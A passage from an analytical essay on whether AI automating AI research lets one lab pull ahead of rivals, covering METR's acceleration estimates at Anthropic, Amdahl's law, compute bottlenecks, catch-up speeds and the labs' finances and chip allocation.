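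With the high value, a software-only explosion is possible if the returns to research are strong enough. With the low value, an explosion requires ideas to get so much easier to find as algorithms improve that human researchers could set one off by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, and people have been doing AI research for decades without setting one off.

The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their headcounts include staff who don't do research. They also had no record of how much computing power each lab used for experiments, so they took a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training spending was 1:3 in 2024 and applied it to every lab in every year. This especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of frontier experiments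 never changed. The ratio also depends heavily on what counts as "training": in Denain and Wu's later figures, final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

How much a lab can learn with its chips depends on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from tests a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. Human researchers already use small tests this way to some extent. Automated researchers would get more from the same chips if they were better than people at learning from small tests, but nobody outside the labs seems to know whether they are.

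AI labour can also help a lab use more chips. Brown told investors that Anthropic started working with AMD's chips in 2026. Adapting the company's software to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. This time, Anthropic gave the job to its model Mythos, which got Claude running on the new chips in three days with almost no human help. This lets Anthropic buy from suppliers whose chips it would otherwise have had trouble using, though it doesn't create any chips.

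Still, if computing power turns out to be the main limit, as Anthropic expects under full recursive self-improvement, the lab that already has the most computing power would gain the most from automation. The first lab to automate would progress quickly at first, then have to wait for its next data centre. A rival that automated later but had twice as many chips might overtake it.

### How quickly do rivals catch up?

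In the example, the follower needed to copy 5% of the gap each month to cancel the effect of compounding. At that rate, it would take about 14 months to copy half of an advantage. A follower that could copy half in six months would be copying at almost 12% a month, and the gap would shrink.

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a company catching up. By Amodei's account, its V3 model, released in December 2024, came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money. Its R1 model of January 2025 essentially replicated OpenAI's o1, which had introduced a new way of training models to reason. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. Amodei expected American labs, in turn, to copy any of DeepSeek's efficiency tricks that they hadn't already found.

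He said it happened so fast because the new training method was at an early stage, when spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could afford to join in. He expected this to end as the leaders spent hundreds of millions and then billions. That seems reasonable for methods that need a lot of chips, but less convincing for the small efficiency gains that make up much of AI research, since a rival that hears about a cheaper way to train a model can presumably use it at once.

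A compute multiplier is in one respect easier to protect than a product, because customers can see what a model does but not how efficiently a lab trained it. A lab could slow copying further by keeping both its methods and its best research model to itself. However, people who change jobs take much of what they know with them. Automation might reduce this leak if a lab comes to need fewer people who know how everything works.

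### What a lead is worth

A lead can bring in money quickly but also shrink quickly, as Anthropic's did in 2026. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put the company ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns xAI. It credited this largely to Anthropic's early focus on business customers, so automated research isn't the only way to get ahead. Axios also warned that the lead "could be fleeting". By the third quarter, Mowshowitz writes, Anthropic was struggling relative to OpenAI. Customers had complained about some of its models, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion, which he considered disappointing.

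So customers seem to switch to the better model within months. This supports the idea that a lead is valuable, but it also suggests the lead is less durable, because customers who switch to the best model this quarter can switch away in the next. This evidence doesn't test the 2023 pitch deck, which was about the years after 2026, but the leading companies have kept changing places for longer than an investor might have expected from its wording.

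A leading company can also more easily raise the money for chips that would extend its lead. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. Investors and suppliers wouldn't agree to such sums for a company they expected to fall behind. In the example, such spending would raise the leader's 0.05 to 0.06, and its lead would grow in months as well as in units.

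A lab might also get better at AI research without getting much better at anything customers want. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as finding ways to train models more cheaply, from "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. If the narrow ones improve much faster, a lab could have an excellent automated researcher but ordinary products. It would then have to rely on patient investors to fund its next round of chips, while a rival with worse algorithms but better products could pay for them out of revenue.

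Some rivals can afford chips without being ahead. In June, Axios warned that Anthropic's lead might not last, mainly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure.

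## Is AI speeding up AI research enough for a lead to grow?

Automated research widens a company's lead only if AI makes that company's models improve faster and rivals don't get the same boost. The best evidence on the speed-up comes from Anthropic, which published internal measurements in June 2026 and later let METR examine its data. There is much less evidence on the gap between companies.

### Eight times the code

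For Anthropic's first four years, the amount of code each engineer added to its codebase hardly changed. According to Anthropic's June essay, by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude was writing more than 80% of it. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality.

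Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, the eightfold figure would mean that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. This held under every standard economic model that Kwa (2026) tried. Others at METR disagree with this analysis. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about concise code. If Claude uses twice as many lines as a person for the same job, eight times the code is only four times the finished work.

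Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have given to a person. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned an engineer to this for four years, so the fixes didn't save that much time, and it isn't clear that fewer errors make the next model better.

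Anthropic avoided this problem in a March 2026 poll by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway. It asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

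People are often wrong about how much AI helps them. METR (2025) ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The slowdown is surely out of date, since the trial used tools from early 2025, but developers may still misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The March poll was a different survey, but it still relied on people imagining how their work would have gone without AI.

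Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the fourfold figure would radically change one's forecasts if it were true. It called the evidence for acceleration from Mythos extremely limited and argued that companies could easily provide better evidence.

### From fixed goals to open questions

Anthropic also has results that don't rely on self-assessment. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

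A 52-fold speed-up here depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast. Expert engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains frontier models. When Google's AlphaEvolve worked on real training code, it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The comparison between models is more useful. In less than a year, Claude went from doing somewhat worse than a skilled person could in an afternoon to doing far better, at least when someone else had set the goal.

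Claude has also improved at vaguer problems. In May 2026, it succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted only clear successes that needed no corrections. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation. Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimated the work would normally have taken two or three days.

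This 76% doesn't show that Claude is a better researcher than OpenAI's model, which had a 35% success rate in October on tasks of four to eight hours. Anthropic sorted its sessions by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI sorted its tasks by how long they would take a person, and an open-ended problem can take little time.

Choosing what to try next remains harder for AI. In Anthropic's next-step test, its best model's score rose from 51% to 64% at moments when the researcher had taken a detour, but the models beat the researcher only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well. With those scores, a model would match the researcher overall only if about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours, and Anthropic's researchers presumably choose better than that.

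### Amdahl's law

Even a huge speed-up in part of a job can have a modest effect on the whole. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to eight and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could go at most five times as fast.

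At that point, a lab gains more by giving AI more of the work than by making it faster at what it already does. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 3.6 times. Making that 80% a hundred times as fast raises the overall speed-up to 4.8 times, but extending the tenfold speed-up to 90% of the work raises it to 5.3 times.

The law also helps interpret Anthropic's September figure that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development. If that means 26% of the time the work would take without Claude, then the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did its share instantly. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with the work that people still lead.

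The law already applies at Anthropic. As engineers began producing more code, reviewing it became a bottleneck, and a Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Staff also come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Research is a little more flexible than the formula implies. A researcher waiting for one experiment can start another, and when code takes little effort to write, it may be worth doing projects differently. But if everyone starts more experiments that need the same chips, the waits get longer.

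### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure how fast a lab's models improve, which is the result the lab cares about. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models.

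The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It calls this estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no speedup, to 2.9.

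The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued as before, which one could still argue from the public models alone. But when METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

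The public can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. So publishing it presumably wouldn't settle the matter.

The access did reveal a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described an overall speedup above two as plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator.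 METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Did AI cause the doubling?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If that is right and the pace has doubled, then without AI's extra help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and it says the 80% estimate is substantially uncertain.

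The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates from 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's earlier speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So perhaps Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later, and people are mistaking them for the effect of automated research.

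This is a good objection. It would also help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when all developers' models are included, since OpenAI had already sped up before October 2025. It doesn't refute METR, which saw internal evidence about the cause and already allows that other factors helped at the start. But the reasons behind the 80% are redacted, so outsiders can't fully weigh METR's explanation against the public one.

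Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found, in *dprkay's Shortform*, that a one-time jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. On this account, progress did accelerate, but part of the apparent doubling comes from a new and larger family of models, which a company can't introduce every few months.

So far Anthropic's pace has increased only once, which fits either explanation, but the next year should make them easier to tell apart. If Anthropic sped up because it adopted a better training method, its models should keep improving at roughly the new pace, as nostalgebraist says OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI's help is the main cause, and better models give more help, the pace should keep rising.

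### What a doubling would imply

If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because labs train them with more computing power and find better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. If computing power used to provide a third of the progress and algorithms two thirds, doubling the total means that algorithms must now provide five thirds of the old total, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If the original split was half and half, they must provide three times as much. Cotra widens this range of 2.5 to 3 to a range of 2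 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of the product of labour and computing power. With the same chips, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times the labour. Here, ten times the labour means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

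Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from the company's internal models, surprisingly close to Cotra's figure of ten. The match doesn't confirm her figure, because she says the true one could be substantially higher or lower, and there are good reasons to expect staff to estimate such gains poorly.

Cotra's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of 2.58 and roughly zero. If the low estimate were right, extra labour would have been useless without extra experiments, and AI could hardly have doubled the pace by adding labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore argues that the result rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. The argument holds only if AI caused the speed-up.

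Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of intelligence explosions, separates when AI will fully automate research from whether progress would then keep accelerating. He now expects full automation much sooner, but has changed his mind only moderately about an explosion. A shortage of chips could still start to slow progress a bit later, and some algorithms may only work, or only be discoverable, at larger scales of training. If so, automated researchers could not find them until the next data centre opened, however many researchers there were.

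Others have extrapolated the trend. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's judgment deserves some weight because it had access to Anthropic's analysis of bottlenecks, although Anthropic redacted that analysis.

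But the same assessment found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested to them it might do so soon. For now, the doubling seems to come from people working with very good AI assistants. Projecting this trend to full automation assumes that AI will take over the parts that people still mostly do themselves.

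METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found no appreciable acceleration in published results on algorithmic optimization, the search for faster or cheaper ways to compute things. METR had expected to find some. Yet in January, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, with a simple model and trivial computing costs. The public record may show no acceleration because labs keep their most valuable improvements to themselves, or because small gains on neat problems add little overall.

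### Google DeepMind sees no speed-up, then credits one

Google DeepMind gave a very different account of its own work in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some components with people still involved.

This was despite Google's programmers using AI. Decrypt reported at the time that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and investment by the organisation.

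Anthropic and Google both had AI writing most of their code, but Anthropic's progress seems to have doubled in speed while Google's didn't noticeably change. A high share of AI-written code evidently isn't enough to speed up a lab. The difference could come from how much people still have to steer the agents, how good each company's agents are, or the different indexes and baselines the two companies use.

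Less than two months later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more like Anthropic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The newspaper uses the term to mean AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors.

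In that loose sense, the remark doesn't quite contradict the October report. AI can help with nearly everything a lab does without making the whole process much faster, as Amdahl's law shows. It's also possible that Google's work sped up during the autumn. But the October finding is better evidence until Google publishes a new measurement, because it came from an assessment that looked for a speed-up, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for one.

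### Is anyone pulling away?

If Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in the year to October 2026 while Google made one, Anthropic should have gained roughly a year on Google, measured at the old pace. That would be a large change in an industry where companies are often only months apart, and there is little public sign of it.

Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported in July that some Google staff felt one step behind competitors. A DeepMind employee said Google hadn't prioritized coding agents because it was racing to defend its search business from ChatGPT. If automated research were already producing runaway leads, a lab that hadn't prioritized coding agents should have kept falling behind.

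By 1 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on key benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026). Google gave only selected partners access at first, so few outsiders could test how well those scores carried over to ordinary work. Still, Google seems to have caught up, and by its own account it did so with more chips and investment, without much acceleration from AI. This fits the possibility that a company with enough computing power can make up for automating late.

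The comparison is with OpenAI, not Anthropic, which might have been ahead of both companies. But Anthropic was struggling commercially against OpenAI at about that time, which would be surprising if it had a year's lead over a company that had matched OpenAI's model. It's more likely that Anthropic used much of its faster progress to catch up. In nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI sped up in 2024 and overtook the others, then Anthropic sped up a year later, caught up with OpenAI and passed it.

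So far the lead has moved between companies, and no company has kept extending it. This is only weak evidence about the future, because agents that can do much research are new. OpenAI couldn't have used automated research to extend its 2024 lead, because such research didn't exist yet. Anthropic's acceleration, if AI caused it, has lasted about a year at most.

A gap in benchmark points can also mislead, as with the two imaginary companies three months apart. By dprkay's figure for METR's trend, Anthropic's models now gain about 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the acceleration. A five-point lead therefore represented about four months of progress at the old pace but represents only about two at the new one.

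Time is the better measure. Someone would record when the leader and each rival first had a model that reached each of several levels of capability. If a rival was three months late at one level, four at the next and six at the one after, the lead would be growing. If it was three months late each time, the lead would not be growing, though both companies might be accelerating. The record would have to cover several generations of models, since a single delayed training run could produce a three-month gap.

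It would also have to use the dates when companies first had their models internally. A lab may hold back a model for safety testing or to use in its own research, in which case release dates would make the lab look slower than it is. The tests would also need enough hard questions to distinguish the best models. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models get close to full marks.

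Even a growing lag wouldn't prove that automated research had caused it, because the leader might have bought more chips. Anyone tracking the lag would also need to know each lab's research compute, and check whether labs that had automated more of their work improved faster than others with similar compute. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway through.

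## How strongly do paying customers pull the other way?

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their research with money from customers and investors. Customers mostly want AI to do work other than AI research, such as writing code for a bank or summarizing a contract. AI research is a tiny part of the work that companies might pay AI to do, so a lab guided only by revenue would use its chips to serve customers and automate its own research later.

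### The bill for chips

In 2025, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes these figures from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Nearly half of the spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay; including it would bring the loss to $13.5 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter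 as its adjusted losses widen*, quotes the Journal's assessment that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and its operating loss was $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had bought $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and recorded $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a 15% operating margin excluding the donations and pay in shares.

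Anthropic's operating figures are a better guide than its net loss to whether customers cover the cost of the business. Of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

Anthropic's future bills are a bigger problem. It has committed to spending $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. AP reports that $70 billion of this is due within twelve months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the amount due. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the spending.

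Anthropic's customers haven't made a matching commitment. They can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Around 250 of them each brought in at least $10 million over the previous year, so a few hundred purchasing decisions could noticeably change Anthropic's revenue. A research discovery can help Anthropic pay its suppliers only once it leads to something customers buy or attracts more investment.

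### When shares fall

Investors became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November. Reuters named financing and the returns on AI spending among investors' worries. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in the two months to the end of November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. The paper predates the fall, but its conclusion probably still holds for Anthropic over the next year. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice its commitments due within twelve months. A lower share price would mainly make raising money later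 more expensive.

OpenAI looks more exposed because it loses more money and needs outside funding sooner. It also damaged its credibility just before the market fell. In October, it reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

The large technology companies that build most of the data centres also have less cash to spare. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings or outside money to keep building at the same pace.

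If investment gets scarcer, labs will have to fund more of their research from revenue, which makes customers' demands more important. But a company with a weaker product would also find it harder to raise money, so it might be reluctant to cut research spending even then.

### Most of the value is somewhere else

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a broader argument against putting research first. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they criticize the popular view that AI will change the economy mainly by automating research and development. They cite Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which three of the five ways AI could help humanity are kinds of research, and describe Hassabis as similarly enthusiastic.

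Erdil and Barnett expect more growth to come from AI doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy than from AI doing research. This is partly because they estimate that research and development contributed only about a fifth of past growth in labour productivity, or output per hour of work. The rest came from things like giving workers more equipment and organizing their work better. If productivity grows by 2% a year, research accounts for 0.4 percentage points, so doubling its contribution would raise growth only to 2.4%.

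They also doubt that AI could fully automate research much earlier than other work. Besides reasoning about abstract problems, researchers handle equipment, coordinate with other people and deal with unexpected failures, so a system that could replace them entirely could probably replace most other workers as well. In AI research the equipment is mostly computers, which removes some practical obstacles, but experiments still need chips.

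The historical estimate has two weaknesses. Companies buy more machines partly because research has improved them, so some of the growth credited to equipment ultimately depends on research. And people have never increased research effort as suddenly as AI might allow, so the past is a poor guide to the effects of such an increase. Still, Erdil and Barnett are probably right that the market for all work is vastly larger than the market for AI research.

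But that doesn't tell a particular company what to automate first. Erdil and Barnett look at where the whole economy's gains would come from, while a lab wants a larger share of those gains. Suppose customers spend $1 trillion a year on AI labour, only $10 billion of it on AI research. A lab with a fifth of the market earns $200 billion. If automating its research improves its models enough to raise its share to a quarter, it earns another $50 billion a year, five times the value of the entire market for AI research.

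In this example, the lab gains more from research when the broad market is larger, so it could sensibly start by automating its own research even if Erdil and Barnett are completely right about the economy. Anthropic seems to see its business this way. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't "close the loop".

The example depends on the lab turning better research into better products before its competitors do. If every lab automates its research at the same speed, none of them earns the extra $50 billion, though each might keep automating to avoid losing customers.

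It is harder to say how much current revenue a lab should give up for a better position later. A lab would soon run out of money for chips if it turned away most of its customers, but without any research spending its model would soon be outdated and nobody would want it. The labs' computing budgets show roughly where they have settled between these extremes.

### Who gets the chips?

Research used to get most of OpenAI's computing power. In 2024, the company spent around $5 billion on research and training, nearly three quarters of the total, and about $1.8 billion on running models for users, according to the press reports that Epoch AI relies on. Epoch AI later estimated that the split was roughly even in 2025.

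Epoch AI reports a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research computing in 2025, almost twice the 2024 figure, so OpenAI didn't cut its research to serve more users. But more than half of the growth in its computing went to serving customers. OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing, so some of this capacity brings in money only indirectly, through advertisements or later subscriptions.

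Anthropic gives research a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on serving customers. The second figure is based on reports that Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and a gross margin of 40%, which means it kept 40 cents of each dollar after the direct costs of serving customers. The reported figures were near-final projections from December, so the true ones may differ slightly.

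More recently, Anthropic's prospectus listed $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, against $16.286 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Most of that expense went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

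| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | About $1.8 billion | Nearly three quarters |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion (projected) | Roughly the same | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | About 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than $3 billion | More than half |

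The share of its computing that Anthropic used for customers fell from about 40% to under a third while its revenue grew rapidly. This was possible because Anthropic earned far more from the same amount of computing. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $1.67 of revenue in 2025 and more than $5 in early 2026. The accounting may differ between the two periods, but that probably doesn't explain such a large increase. Customers were paying for more valuable work, or Anthropic was running its models more cheaply, or both.

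High revenue per chip could support either side of the argument. It lets a lab serve its customers with fewer chips and use the rest for research. But it also means the lab gives up more revenue for each chip it uses for research, since that chip might earn five times its cost serving customers. Anthropic evidently either thought its research was worth that much or couldn't sell much more.

The research spending in these accounts also covers more than AI doing AI research. Most of it pays for experiments and training, including work on models that customers will use a few months later. A company run entirely for its customers would still spend a lot on this, so the large research budgets reflect how much the labs value better models and can't be used to measure their interest in automated researchers.

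### The price of a researcher's agents

According to OpenAI's August figures, its median researcher used $600 worth of agents a day at list prices, or $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million over the same period. OpenAI might have sold that capacity to customers instead. At October's higher daily figures, the totals would be $600,000 and $5.75 million.

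When a researcher uses $600 worth of model output, OpenAI loses $600 in sales only if its chips are already busy and customers are waiting to pay full price. If a data centre can produce $100 million worth of output a day and customers want $120 million worth, anything researchers use displaces a sale. But if customers want only $80 million worth, researchers can use the remaining $20 million worth for little more than the cost of electricity.

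Customer demand also falls in the evening when offices close. Agents can work through the night, so a lab can run some internal work while customers need fewer chips. With careful scheduling, it could give its researchers a lot of computing power without turning many customers away.

Capacity was scarce for much of 2026. Epoch AI estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- or fourfold. In May, Parekh described a shortage of computing power that was slowing Anthropic's growth, as customers adopted its coding agent faster than the company could find chips. Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases suggest that the shortage continued into the autumn, since a company with idle chips has no reason to pay extra for more.

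Customers also seem unwilling to buy unlimited amounts at list price. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. OpenAI cut prices to attract businesses. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, many of which found AI's savings disappointing. Altman called concern about AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". A lab that tried to sell all the capacity its researchers use would probably have to lower its prices, so it would earn less than $150,000 for the median researcher's share.

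If a lab can rent more chips, a researcher's agents cost it whatever the extra chips cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, and spent about $4 billion running its models. At that ratio, output that would sell for $150,000 would cost about $100,000 to produce. The actual cost was probably lower, because the $4 billion also covered people who used ChatGPT for free. At Anthropic's ratio for early 2026, the same output would cost less than $28,000.

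The list price can also understate what a company loses when a chip shortage drives a customer to a competitor. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that its customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much as they did then. If it loses a customer early, it loses that growth as well as the first sale. This matters most when customers are choosing a supplier and are likely to stay for years, although the quick changes in market position during 2026 suggest that many switch sooner.

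Even so, the agents' output is a small part of the trade-off so far. If 1,000 researchers each used an average of $2,000 worth a day, that would total $500 million a year at list prices, about 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing power in 2026. The headcount and the average are invented, but the share would stay small unless they were far too low. Experiments and training use much more computing power, and agents increase that use when they help researchers start more experiments.

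### When priorities clashed

The labs' behaviour under pressure may be more informative than their normal budgets. In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. According to The Wall Street Journal and The Information, he told staff in a memo that OpenAI would postpone work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

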